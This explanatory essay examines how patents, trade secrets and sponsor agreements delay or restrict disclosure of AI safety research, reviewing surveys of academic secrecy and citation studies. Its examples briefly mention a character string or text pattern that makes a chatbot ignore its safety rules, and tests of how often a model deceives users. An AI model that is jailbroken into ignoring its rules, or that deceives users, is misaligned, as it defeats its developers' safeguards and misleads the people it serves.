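# How patents and commercial incentives affect the disclosure of AI safety research

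## How can patents and commercial interests affect whether a finding is shared?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Universities, non-profit institutes and the companies that build AI systems all do this research. Its value depends heavily on who learns the results, because a developer cannot fix a weakness that another laboratory has found but not disclosed. The results can also be worth money. A company may want to sell a protective technique, or may prefer that its customers never read about a weakness in its product. Patents and trade secret law help owners protect this commercial value. A patent is a time-limited legal right to stop others from using an invention, which a state grants in return for the owner publishing how the invention works. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects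 only while its owner keeps it secret.

How much patents and commercial interests affect sharing depends on the type of result. A *security finding* shows that an AI or other computer system can be attacked or made to fail, for instance that a certain string of characters makes a chatbot ignore its developer's rules. A *safety method* makes a system safer or harder to attack, such as a filter that catches those strings. An *evaluation result* is a measurement of what a system can do or how it behaves, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test. Safety methods are the easiest to sell. Security findings and evaluation results affect a company mostly through its reputation, since bad results may put customers off and good ones may attract them.

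### What a patent covers

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants patents that last up to 20 years from filing. The invention must work, be new, and not be an obvious change to something that already exists. In exchange for the patent, the applicant must explain to the public how to make and use the invention. USPTO's *Nonprovisional (Utility) Patent Application Filing Guide* (2023) calls for enough detail that a person skilled in the field could do both. The description ends with the claims, numbered sentences that state exactly what others may not do without the owner's permission.

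A flaw in an AI model is unlikely to qualify for a patent. Patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and the USPTO excludes laws of nature, physical phenomena, abstract ideas and mere suggestions. A model's misbehavior on a certain input is a fact about something that already exists, so the person who discovers it has not invented anything to claim. A procedure for screening such inputs, or for training the model to resist them, is a process and may qualify if it is new and not obvious. An automated tool that searches for flaws may qualify on the same terms. Evaluation scores are also facts, but the testing apparatus that produces them may be patentable.

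Patent protection is uncertain even for techniques when they are implemented in software. Calvin and Leung (2020) note in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce. A safety method that amounts to a piece of mathematics may therefore not qualify for a patent.

### Why publishing first can destroy the right

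An invention must be new on the day the patent application is filed, and an inventor's own earlier paper can mean that it no longer counts as new. Europe applies this rule strictly. According to the European Patent Office's *European Patent Guide*, the existing knowledge that counts against an application includes "everything made available to the public anywhere in the world" before the filing date, in writing, in speech or by use. Even an applicant's own conference talk counts. The guide lists two exceptions, both limited to the six months before filing: an evident abuse against the applicant, such as a leak in breach of confidence, and display at certain officially recognised international exhibitions, which is rare in practice.

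US law is more lenient and gives inventors a one-year grace period in which they can still file for a patent after they publish. But USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent* warns that publishing before filing may rule out patents in other countries. A university that hopes to license an invention worldwide therefore has to follow the European rule.

The same office offers a fast way to do so. Since 1995 inventors have been able to file a provisional application, which needs a written description of the invention but no formal claims. The office does not examine it, and it lapses after 12 months unless a full application follows. The provisional application fixes the filing date and starts a priority year under the Paris Convention, a treaty with 176 member countries by USPTO's count. Applications the inventor files in other member countries within that year are treated as if filed on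 the first date, and a publication in the meantime does not invalidate them. Once the provisional application is filed, the authors can publish what it describes.

The application itself stays confidential for much longer. US law (*35 USC 122*, OpenJurist) requires the patent office to keep applications confidential, then publish them promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date. That period covers the priority year, in which applicants decide where else to file, plus six months. An applicant who withdraws before it ends can keep the invention secret, because the office does not publish applications that are no longer pending. Until the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, US applications could stay confidential until grant. The treatise chapter *Publication of Pending Nonprovisional Applications* describes the resulting "submarine" patents, which owners deliberately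 kept pending for years, to the dismay of competitors who were already using the technology when the patents appeared. Under USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can still keep a US application confidential beyond 18 months by certifying that no application will follow in a country with 18-month publication.

The patent office must keep the application confidential, but the inventor is free to post the paper or ask the office to publish the application sooner.

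### Trade secrets, the opposite choice

A trade secret needs no application and has no expiry date. USPTO's *Trade secret policy* lists three requirements under US law: the information must have economic value because it is not generally known, others must be unable to obtain it by proper means, and the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Protection ends if any of these is no longer met. According to training slides from NIST, the US standards institute, a single unprotected disclosure, such as in a speech or a technical paper, can end it. A researcher's publication is therefore a direct threat to a company's trade secrets, but a company that has filed for a patent loses little by it.

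Secrecy gives no protection against someone who finds the same thing independently. According to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, it is also lawful to learn a secret by studying or testing a product on public sale, unless a legal duty forbids the tester from doing so. Breaking a confidentiality agreement is unlawful, though the EU rules make an exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It is far from clear whether a technical weakness in a model would count as misconduct.

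Whether a patent reduces disclosure depends on what its owner would have done without one. A university group would usually have published openly, so a patent can only delay disclosure, but a company might well have kept the finding secret. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication*, which examined how gene patents affect research, reports that several organisations argued that strong patents remove the need for commercial secrecy. Companies also have commercial reasons to be open. Calvin and Leung describe AI developers that patent heavily, mainly to deter lawsuits, while sharing code and papers to attract customers and staff. Apple, long known for secrecy, began letting its machine-learning researchers publish in 2017, after its culture had made recruitment difficult.

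### Why universities patent

Before 1980 the US government usually kept the rights to inventions made with its money and licensed them to anyone who asked. Companies saw little point in developing a product that a competitor could copy under the same licence. COGR's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2021), a guide from an association of research universities, says the government held about 28,000 patents in 1980 and industry had licensed fewer than 5% of them.

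The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities keep ownership of inventions made with federal grants and grant exclusive licences to them. The university must share the royalties with the inventor and spend what remains, after costs, on research or education, so patenting became a source of income for both. Universities set up technology transfer offices to patent and license their researchers' inventions, and the profession's US association grew from 113 members in 1979 to more than 3,000 in 2020. That growth shows how far universities took up the opportunity, but it is not evidence that their researchers published any later. Inside Higher Ed's *Ep. 218* (2026) presents university technology transfer as possibly under threat.

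The act does not forbid early publication. The statute, reproduced at OpenJurist's *35 USC 202*, normally gives a university two years after reporting an invention to decide whether to keep it. If a paper has already started the one-year US filing period, the statute lets the agency set an earlier deadline for that decision and requires a university that keeps the invention to file for a patent before the year ends. The act applies even if federal money paid for only part of the work. It does not cover a safety project funded entirely by a private foundation, where the grant agreement and the university's own policy apply instead.

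### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a US university group funded by a federal grant and a software company discovers that a certain pattern of text makes an AI assistant ignore its safety rules. The group also devises a filter that catches the pattern. On 2 March 2026, its paper on both is ready to post online.

Suppose the university wants patents in the US and Europe. The researchers send the manuscript to the technology transfer office on 3 March 2026. A patent lawyer adds drawings and a fuller account of the filter, and files a provisional application on 16 March. The paper can go online the next day, without waiting for the later steps in the patent process. The university must file the full US application by 16 January 2027, under a ten-month limit in the Bayh-Dole regulations that the funding agency can extend, and any applications abroad by 16 March 2027. The patent office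 publishes the full application in September 2027.

Suppose the company's contract includes publication review, which lets a sponsor examine a paper before release and delay or stop it. With a 60-day limit, the paper can appear on 1 May. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, generally regards 30 to 60 days as reasonable, according to ALRC. ALRC also cites a 1994 study in which most life-science companies that sponsored research required more than six months. On those terms the group would wait until after 2 September, although the lawyer would still have finished by 16 March.

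Finally, suppose the company takes the filter under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the researchers from revealing it, and builds it into its own product. The researchers then have no set date for publishing the filter's details. If the contract doesn't cover the flaw, they could post that half of the paper immediately, but every other developer would learn about the flaw without learning how to fix it.

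| Course taken | Earliest release of the fix | US patent | European patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post at once, file later | 2 March 2026 | Possible until 2 March 2027 | Lost |
| File first, then post | 17 March 2026 | Possible | Possible |
| 60-day sponsor review, filing meanwhile | 1 May 2026 | Possible | Possible |
| Six-month sponsor review, filing meanwhile | 2 September 2026 | Possible | Possible |
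| Fix kept as a trade secret | None | Not sought | Not sought |

Filing for a patent delayed the group's publication by fifteen days, and a group that wanted only a US patent could have published without waiting. Filing alone therefore doesn't explain a delay of six months or a year.

That cause may still lie in the patent system. A provisional application protects only what it describes, so a lawyer may advise the group to test several more versions of the filter before filing. Publishing the first version also makes later improvements harder to patent, because the group's own paper counts as existing knowledge. ALRC quotes a similar explanation, that preliminary findings may need more work before filing and institutions may save up small advances until together they amount to a patentable invention. The trade body AusBiotech told the same inquiry that delays would be minimal, because journals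 treat manuscripts as confidential and take a long time to publish anyway. That argument is weaker in AI, where researchers routinely post papers online before journal review.

### Four different effects

The group might also publish on time but refuse to share the filter's code or the test data, so that nobody else can check the result or build on it. This kind of withholding is less visible than a delay because it doesn't affect the paper's publication date.

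A third effect is that patents can deter others from using a published finding. Even when everything about the filter is public, another laboratory may drop it from its own work because it fears a patent claim or is unwilling to negotiate a licence. In the extreme case, which legal scholars call an anticommons, so many parties hold rights over pieces of knowledge that the knowledge is underused.

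The fourth effect is a shift in what people study. A group that hopes for licensing income may work on filters, which it can patent, and neglect evaluations, which it mostly cannot. This effect is the hardest to detect because a study that nobody started can't produce a delayed paper or a refused request. Evidence about one effect is of little use in judging the others, since researchers could publish promptly and still have shifted towards work that sells.

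### Other reasons for silence

Researchers also withhold findings for reasons unrelated to money. They may fear that a rival will use their data to reach the next result first and take the credit. Preparing code for others to use takes time, and few employers reward that work. Some worry about legal risk, for instance that they broke a company's terms of use by probing its system, although the company may be threatening them to protect its business.

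In security work, the main reason to hold back a finding is fear of misuse. CERT/CC, a US centre that helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws, warns that announcing a flaw before a fix exists can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. It prefers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a procedure in which the finder tells the vendor and suggests a timetable, the two negotiate, sometimes through a third party, and they publish together. They typically leave out critical details, such as working attack code, to slow down anyone who would exploit the flaw.

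Other motives for delay are easy to confuse with commercial ones. A US survey of university life scientists in 1994–95, which ALRC summarises, counted delays of more than six months. Its total combined delays for patent applications and ownership disputes with delays to protect a scientific lead or slow the spread of unwelcome results, so it cannot show how much of the delay patents caused.

Dates alone can mislead in the same way. If the group in the example had reported the flaw to the assistant's developer on 2 March and agreed to wait 90 days, the paper would have come out on 31 May, eleven weeks after the patent filing. An outsider who knew only the filing and publication dates might well blame the patent for the delay, even though the group was waiting only for the flaw to be repaired.

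## How often do academic scientists and engineers delay or withhold results, and why?

Researchers who study secrecy in science have mostly asked scientists about their motives, because publication dates don't show why results were delayed. Most of these surveys cover the life sciences, where universities patent heavily and company funding is common. David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital ran several of the main ones. There is much less evidence on computer science and engineering, the fields closest to AI safety.

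### Delay and refusal in the life sciences

In a 1994–95 survey of 2,167 university life scientists, 19.8% had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years (Blumenthal et al., 1997). That figure includes delays unrelated to patents, so it is only an upper bound on the share who had waited that long for a patent. In *For Money or Glory?*, a study of secrecy in three academic fields, Hong and Walsh (2008) report that respondents cited patent issues most often, closely followed by concern for scientific priority (credit for being first).

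About 9% of the respondents had refused outright to share results with another university scientist. Their most common reason was protecting their scientific priority, followed by the expense or scarcity of the material. They mentioned commercial reasons less often.

In 2000 the Boston group surveyed scientists at the 100 US universities that received the most NIH money. The sample included extra geneticists, who had many ties to companies. In all, 1,849 people answered, or 64% of those eligible, and several papers drew on their answers. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) summarises the one on requests for the data, information or materials behind published papers. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) covers what geneticists kept to themselves before publication. A later paper by Blumenthal and colleagues used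 a broader definition of withholding that included leaving findings out of talks, conversations and manuscripts. ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees* (2006) gives that paper's main results.

| Group | What respondents reported for the previous three years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Life scientists, 1994–95 | Delayed a publication by more than six months | 19.8% |
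| Life scientists, 1994–95 | Refused to share results with another university scientist | 9% |
| Geneticists, 2000 | Asked for something behind a published paper and met at least one refusal | 47% |
| Geneticists, 2000 | Refused such a request | 12% |
| Geneticists, 2000 | Withheld results from other academics before publication | About 30% |
| Geneticists, 2000 | Withheld in any form | 44% |
| Other life scientists, 2000 | Withheld in any form | 32% |

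Among geneticists who had withheld material or information related to a published paper, 80% said that producing it took too much effort, according to Campbell and Bendavid. 64% said they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own. For unpublished results, protecting the chance to publish mattered most. In the American Scientist figures, 75% of those who had withheld results called protecting their students' ability to publish "very important", and 67% said the same of their own. Only 21% said so of honouring an agreement with an industry sponsor.

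The fear of losing credit had some basis. Among geneticists who had shared unpublished work, 35% reported that a rival had "scooped" them by publishing the result first, but 52% said that sharing had led to collaboration and new publications.

In the 2000 survey, 28% of geneticists said that a refusal to share had left them unable to confirm published research, and Hong and Walsh add that 21% had abandoned a promising line of work for the same reason.

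### What "at least once in three years" measures

The 47% figure is less alarming given that, in the same survey, colleagues had turned down only about 10% of requests. A researcher who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of being refused at least once. The share of researchers who have been refused therefore rises with the number of requests they make, even if their colleagues remain just as willing to share.

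The figure for delays has the same problem, because Blumenthal's survey counted scientists rather than papers. If every respondent in 1994–95 had published ten papers in three years, and each of the 19.8% had held back just one, only about 2% of the papers would have been late.

Self-reporting also distorts the figures, because people may forget a refusal or prefer not to admit it. Life scientists in the 2000 survey had received an average of about 19 requests each, so a 10% refusal rate would mean nearly two refusals per person. If the 12% of geneticists who admitted refusing had made all of these refusals, each would have turned down about 16 requests. A few sought-after laboratories may have refused that many, but it seems more likely that many respondents under-reported, or that they did not count an unanswered letter as a refusal although the sender did.

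Checking for the data directly avoids this difficulty. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* searched for the data behind published studies of human genetic variation and repeatedly e-mailed the studies' authors when it was missing. It found that 23.2% of the datasets could not be obtained from the publication or the sources it pointed to, and 16.6% were still missing after the e-mails. In most cases where data was missing at first, the published study gave only statistics derived from it. This method gives a more reliable rate than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't show why data is missing, such as whether a scientist is protecting a patent or has lost the file.

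Campbell's group repeated its survey in 2013 with many of the same questions. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) reports 1,165 usable responses, a response rate of 41%. The shares of faculty who had refused a request or had one refused did not differ significantly from those in 2000. But over three years, scientists received an average of 10.8 requests, down from 19.4, and made 6.6, down from 8.4. They also made an average of 8.4 requests to third-party repositories, which hold data for many laboratories.

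If scientists made fewer requests but the same percentage of them had at least one refused, colleagues may have been refusing a larger share of requests. Scientists could have been getting the material that was easy to share from the repositories instead. The lower response rate also makes any comparison less certain, since scientists interested in sharing may be more willing to answer questions about it.

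### What sponsors and universities allow

Some contracts, signed before the research begins, provide for a delay in publishing the results. In the 1994 company survey that ALRC cites, 58% of the 210 sponsors required delays of more than six months. Campbell and Bendavid report that more than 80% of sponsoring companies said their agreements sometimes required academics to keep results secret before a patent filing. An NIH review of a set of academic-industry relationships found that a fifth of them let the company delay publication for more than six months.

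A study of sponsored research agreements by Thursby and Thursby (1999) points to shorter waits. According to Hong and Walsh's summary, 32% of the agreements included a right to delay publication, and the delay averaged 2.6 months. This average is not directly comparable with companies' answers about what they require, and the samples also differ. The study also found that 58% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from a paper before submission. This may be the more serious restriction, because a deletion does not change the publication date and readers cannot notice it.

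Universities can refuse such terms, but many had no rule against them. Campbell and Bendavid surveyed the senior technology transfer officers at 100 universities in 2001, and 79 replied. Of those, 72% said their university prohibited research that could never be published without the sponsor's consent. Only 47% said their university banned contracts that delayed publication for longer than a patent filing needs. University policies do appear to set an outer limit. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that no North American university was known to let a sponsor delay publication beyond twelve months.

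Nearly all the officers agreed that academics should share freely after publication, but only about 30% thought they should do so before. Roughly half agreed that scientists should keep new findings secret to secure priority in commercial use.

The officers' other answers show that academics often publish without waiting for a patent. In the previous year, 94% of the officers had seen at least one foreign patent application fail because the results were already public, and 82% had seen a US application fail for the same reason. Half had lost an existing commercial partner after a publication. These figures again count officers who had seen something happen at least once, and their offices filed about 35 full applications a year on average. Even so, if researchers at a university routinely held papers back until the lawyers had finished, its office should have seen very few such failures.

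*"Open science" meets commercial realities* reports interviews with Australian synthetic biologists. One scientist recalled that the university's commercialisation office wanted the group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process, which the scientist thought impossible for academics. Some of the university scientists ignored the office or went around it, so a strict patent policy may have less effect on publication than its wording suggests.

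Researchers who keep a result from the public can still share it with colleagues. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline pointed out to the ALRC inquiry that an inventor can share confidential information under a suitable agreement and still file for a patent later. This helps known collaborators, but a laboratory that has never heard of the result will not know to ask for it.

### Computer science, engineering and mathematics

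*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* (Vogeli et al., 2006) surveyed 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The main group worked in the life sciences, and trainees in computer science and chemical engineering served as a comparison. Overall, 23% had asked for and been refused information, data, materials or programming connected with published research. About 8% had refused a request concerning their own published work. Half said that withholding had slowed their research.

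According to ScienceBlog, life-science trainees were more likely to have had a request refused, but trainees in computer science and engineering were more likely to have refused someone else's. This may be because life scientists often ask for cell lines and other materials that the head of a laboratory controls, while a computer science student can personally decide whether to send code. With all fields combined, trainees with industry support and those in highly competitive groups were more likely to have refused a request.

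*Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018), the largest survey to cover computer science, asked 7,103 faculty members in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publication. Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag* reports that 43% of computer scientists did, the lowest share of any field, and 78% of mathematicians, the highest. Engineers were also low, at about 56%. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* puts physical scientists at about 67% and biologists at about 75%. A publishing specialist at the European Molecular Biology Organization had expected biologists to be more guarded.

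The survey measured willingness to talk about unpublished work, so computer scientists could have a low figure here and still publish quickly. Much of their work appears at conferences, which usually decide on papers faster than journals do. A researcher who posts a paper online the week they finish it has hardly any time to disclose it early.

The reasons also differed between fields. Most researchers who disclosed early wanted feedback or credit, but mathematicians and computer scientists also wanted to attract others to related problems. Thursby and colleagues found that beliefs about norms, competition and commercialisation together accounted for 70% of the variation between fields, but that figure does not separate out the contribution of commercialisation.

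Hong and Walsh compared surveys of US scientists from 1966 and 1998 that asked how safe they felt discussing their current research with others doing similar work. In 1966, 55% of experimental biologists did not feel safe discussing it with everyone, compared with 48% of physicists and 45% of mathematicians. By 1998, the share among biologists had risen to 87%. Across the three fields, the share rose from 49% to 72%, so secrecy also grew outside biology, the field with the strongest commercial ties.

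University patenting expanded greatly in the 32 years between the two surveys, but so did the number of scientists competing for posts and prizes. The share of biologists who worried at least slightly that a rival would reach a result first rose from 63% to 81%. The two surveys cannot show whether patenting or competition made scientists more guarded.

### Patents, company money or rivalry?

Individual cases are no easier to interpret. Hong and Walsh describe one from the race to find better superconductors in the late 1980s. The physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers in which a key formula contained Yb, the symbol for ytterbium, instead of Y, the symbol for yttrium. The wrong formula leaked, and Chu corrected it just before publication. Some competitors accused him of planting the error to mislead reviewers, but Chu called it an honest mistake. He had applied for a patent, and a Nobel Prize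 and large commercial returns both seemed possible. If the error was deliberate, outsiders could not tell whether he meant to protect his chance at the Nobel or at the commercial returns.

To separate the motives, Hong and Walsh put them into one statistical model of the 1998 answers, controlling for field, experience, number of publications, gender and type of university. Concern about being beaten to a result was the strongest predictor of secrecy. Each step up the scale of concern multiplied the odds of a more secretive answer by about 2.2. Industry funding multiplied the odds by 6.4, but this estimate is very imprecise. Their test statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 3.3 for concern about being beaten and 1.2 to 36 for industry funding.

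In the sample as a whole, scientists who had applied for a patent were about as secretive as those who had not. When Hong and Walsh looked at the fields separately, patenting went with greater secrecy among mathematicians and physicists but not among biologists. Computer science may be more like mathematics than biology, so the result for biologists is only weak evidence that patenting doesn't increase secrecy in AI research. Scientists who collaborated with industry researchers were, if anything, less secretive than others, although the evidence for this was weaker.

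Blumenthal's 1997 paper, by contrast, found that scientists who commercialised their research or had research relationships with companies were more likely to have delayed publication. The findings may conflict because the questions differed. A pending patent application is a direct reason to postpone a paper, but competition with other scientists is a reason to keep quiet even when no patent is involved.

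The effect of company money also seems to depend on how researchers measure it. In the American Scientist survey of geneticists, 12% of those with no industry ties usually or always withheld unpublished information at professional conferences, compared with 15% of those whose only industry tie was research funding and 19% of those who stood to gain personally, for instance as consultants or company owners. The article concludes that industry research funding poses little risk to openness and that a personal stake raises the risk slightly.

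In *Delay and Secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011) found a far larger gap among German academics. Of those with industry sponsors, 41% reported partial or full secrecy, compared with 7% of those whose outside funding came from other sources. With other factors held constant, a 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's sponsorship raised the probability of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points.

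These results conflict less than they appear to. Most American geneticists had received some industry support, so those with one small company grant were counted together with those who depended on a single firm. The German study accounted for how dependent scientists were on industry. It also covered restrictions on publishing, which sponsors can write into a contract, while the American figures describe personal habits at conferences. A company grant may delay the paper it funded without much effect on the scientist's general openness.

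Neither study assigned funding at random. Companies may choose projects that are close to becoming products, and researchers might have delayed or withheld those results anyway. This selection could well explain part of the German gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, given the contract terms that sponsors themselves reported.

University policy also adds some pressure to withhold. In the 2013 survey that Pham-Kanter and colleagues describe, 20% of life scientists said that their institution's material transfer agreements, the contracts under which laboratories exchange samples, had discouraged them from sharing. A quarter said the same of other technology transfer policies. These figures reflect scientists' own opinions of what influenced them, and those who dislike paperwork may overstate its effect.

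Many results stay unpublished even when no patent or sponsor is involved. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* reports a Dutch survey of 6,813 academics across all disciplines, in which 17.5% said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication. In AI safety, such a study might find that a protective method doesn't work. Publishing it would save other laboratories time but earn the author little credit.

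### Do grace periods bring papers forward?

*Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings* explains that the risk of losing a patent through careless disclosure can lead scientists to hide discoveries on purpose. If this is common, papers should appear sooner where a grace period removes the risk. Comparing the United States, which has a grace period, with Europe, where the rule is stricter, could test this without relying on what scientists recall about their motives.

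Franzoni and Scellato (2010) tested this with patent-paper pairs, in which an article and a patent describe the same discovery. They found that academic inventors published sooner when they could rely on a grace period. This finding rests on recorded dates, so it is stronger evidence than the survey answers that patent rules affect timing.

The method covers only discoveries that were both patented and published, so it misses findings that were never published. Inventors who choose to file only in the United States may also have less valuable inventions or care more about publishing quickly, and either difference could explain some of the gap. A longer grace period would not reduce delays that a sponsor's contract imposes or that scientists choose in order to stay ahead of rivals.

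### Output and topics of academics who patent

Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) examined the records of 3,862 academic life scientists and found that patenting had a positive effect on the number of papers a scientist published and no effect on the quality of those papers. If patenting kept a large amount of research out of print, academics who patent should publish less than their colleagues.

Scientists who are already having a productive spell are more likely to patent, so a simple comparison of patenters and non-patenters would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore weighted the data so that the two groups had similar histories. This corrects for recorded differences but cannot fully correct for unrecorded ones, such as an unusually good idea that produces a patent and several papers at once.

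Their result is evidence against the view that academics patent instead of publishing, but it provides little evidence about delay. A scientist who holds every paper back for six months still publishes the same number each year after the initial delay. An annual count also misses any code or data that an author leaves out.

Azoulay and colleagues also used several measures of how patentable the papers' content was, and cautiously reported signs that scientists who patented were moving towards questions of commercial interest. A shift towards more applied work is not necessarily a loss, since some applied questions matter more than the ones they replace. But counts of papers would not show any loss, because a researcher who changes topic may publish as much as before.

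## Do patents deter other researchers from building on published results?

A patent may deter other researchers from using a discovery even if the academic who patented it publishes as much as before. Anyone may read and criticise a paper about a patented method, but using the method without permission can infringe the patent. A federal court made clear in *Madey v. Duke* in 2002 that US universities have no general exemption for research. Most of the evidence on whether this legal risk changes what researchers do comes from genetics and biotechnology.

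### The anticommons argument

The best-known statement of the worry that patents deter later research is *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, a 1998 *Science* article by the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg. It starts from the problem of the commons, in which herders overgraze a pasture because nobody can keep others off it. An anticommons is the reverse problem, in which too many people can keep others from using a resource.

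Heller and Eisenberg feared that biomedical research was heading this way, because universities and companies were separately patenting gene fragments, receptors and laboratory tools. In one of their examples, cited in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015), more than 100 US patents included the term "adrenergic receptor" in their claims. Adrenergic receptors are proteins through which adrenaline acts on cells, and a company that wanted to test a drug against the whole family might need permission from many different owners.

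Getting those permissions takes time and may fail. If a project needs ten licences and each negotiation independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35% (0.9^10). With only two licences, it would be 81%. Each negotiation also requires lawyers' time, even if the patent is worth little. Negotiations can fail because universities, companies and public agencies want different things from a deal, and because owners tend to overrate their own patents.

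Even if all ten owners agree, their combined royalties can make a product unprofitable. Suppose that developing and making the product costs 70% of its sales revenue, leaving 30% for royalties. If each owner asks for 5% of sales, the total is 50%, so the company drops the project and the owners get nothing. At 2% each, the project could go ahead and every owner would earn something, but an owner who lowers its own demand to 2% cannot make the other nine do the same. Some owners of research tools also claim reach-through rights, which are rights over whatever the user later discovers. A laboratory can accumulate several of these obligations long before it has anything to sell.

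Sampat and Williams cite a reply in the same issue of *Science*, in which Seide and MacLeod argued from a quick review of the patents that a project might need only a few licences. Edmund Kitch had also argued, in 1977, that a patent on a basic discovery can encourage later work by giving companies a reason to invest in it.

For years the main evidence was anecdotal. The drug company Bristol Myers reportedly abandoned research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of conflicts with patent holders. But the claim surfaced as part of a deal that gave the company a license to a technique for using such proteins without infringing the patents.

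### Citations before and after a patent

Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, ran the first systematic test. They searched for US patents on the discoveries reported in all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999, and found one for 169 of the articles. On average, the patent office granted the patent about three years after the article appeared. Because applications then stayed secret until grant, other scientists could work with a result for years before learning of the patent. If patents deter such work, citations to the article should fall after the grant.

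Murray and Stern used a method called difference-in-differences, which combines a before-and-after comparison with a comparison of patented and unpatented articles. The first comparison alone would mislead because interest in most articles eventually fades anyway, and the second because scientists may patent their better discoveries. The following invented numbers show how the method works.

| Citations per article per year | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
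|---|---|---|---|
| Patented articles | 12 | 8.4 | −30% |
| Unpatented articles of the same age | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Patented articles, if they had aged like the others | 12 | 9.6 | −20% |

Citations fell by 30% for the patented articles and by 20% for the unpatented ones, whose decline was due to age alone. Without a patent, the patented articles would presumably also have fallen by 20%, to 9.6 citations a year. They received 8.4, which is 12.5% less, and this gap is the method's estimate of the patent's effect. Comparing only the years after the grant could hide the effect, because the patented articles still received more citations a year than the unpatented ones (8.4 versus 8).

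Murray and Stern's actual calculation also compared proportional changes, adjusting for each article's age and the calendar year. When they gave every article its own baseline, as in the table, citations fell by just over 9% after the grant. When they adjusted only for recorded features such as the number of authors, citations fell by 15–17%. The working paper therefore gives a range of 9 to 17%, and the published version of the same title (Murray and Stern, 2007) gives "approximately 10 to 20 percent". By the working paper's figures, between one in eleven and one in six researchers who would have built on an article did not do so once it had a patent.

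The decline grew over time. Four years after the grant, citations were more than 25% below their earlier average, although the estimates for individual years were imprecise. The decline was concentrated in articles whose authors all worked for universities or other public bodies. Articles with at least one company author showed no clear drop, perhaps because readers already expect companies to patent.

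The drop was larger for patents that cited many earlier patents, which fits Heller and Eisenberg's argument because a field with more patents probably has more owners. But the drop was no larger for patents on research tools, where the argument predicts the most trouble.

The method assumes that both groups of articles would have aged at the same rate without patents. If patented discoveries tend to attract early attention and then fade, the method would wrongly count that fading as an effect of the patent. Murray and Stern checked this by dropping the unpatented articles and comparing patented ones that had waited different lengths of time for the grant. In the version of this test closest to their simpler models, they again found a decline of 14–17%. They also asked a patent lawyer to read the abstracts of 34 unpatented articles. The lawyer judged 27 of the discoveries clearly patentable,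 so most of the comparison group could have been patented.

Noonan (2009), a patent lawyer, was unpersuaded. He objected that *Nature Biotechnology* publishes applied work that dates quickly, but this is true of both groups and cannot by itself explain the difference between them. A stronger objection was that the study apparently did not examine how much each patent claimed. A narrow patent might leave most of an article's content free to use. Ron Katznelson, a reader of Noonan's post, added that scientists may cite the patent instead of the article once the patent is public. Citations to the article would then fall even if just as many people were using the discovery.

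Citations are an imperfect measure of use in other ways too. Scientists cite papers they have not built on, and a company that puts a method into a product may cite nothing. A missing citation does not show whether a project stopped or continued with a different technique. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) describes citations as an intermediate step, since what matters is whether later innovations appear.

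The most serious limitation came from the same research group. *Intellectual property rights and the evolution of scientific journals as knowledge platforms* (Fehder, Murray and Stern, 2014) found, according to Sampat and Williams, that the effect appeared only in the first few years after the journal's founding. *Nature Biotechnology* took its present name in 1996, so the original study covered exactly those years. Because the result does not hold for later volumes of the same journal, it is a poor basis for predicting how a patent would affect a paper in AI.

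### What scientists say stopped them

Scientists rarely say that patents deter them from building on published results. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) gives the detailed results of a postal survey from late 2004, which the same authors had summarised in 2005. The survey received answers from 414 randomly chosen biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals and public laboratories, a response rate of 40%. Another 93 respondents worked on three heavily patented proteins.

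The survey asked about the last major project each person had seriously considered but not pursued. In the random sample, 62% named lack of funding as an important reason, 60% said they were too busy, and 29% cited too many competing groups. Only 10% cited the terms others demanded for research inputs, and 3% cited patents.

Of the 381 people who answered a question about using patented knowledge, 32 believed they had done so in the previous two years. Four of them had changed their approach because they had difficulty getting access, and five had lost more than a month. Nobody had abandoned a line of research. Of the 23 who answered a question about cost, 22 said the owner had asked for no fee, and the other said it was at most $100.

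These figures are low partly because academics seldom look for patents, and a patent cannot deter a researcher who does not know about it. Only 5% regularly checked whether someone had patented what they were using. Those whose universities had told them to be careful about patents were only slightly more likely to check regularly (5.9%, compared with 4.5% of the rest). Because another 19% did not know whether they had used patented knowledge, infringement was probably more common than reported.

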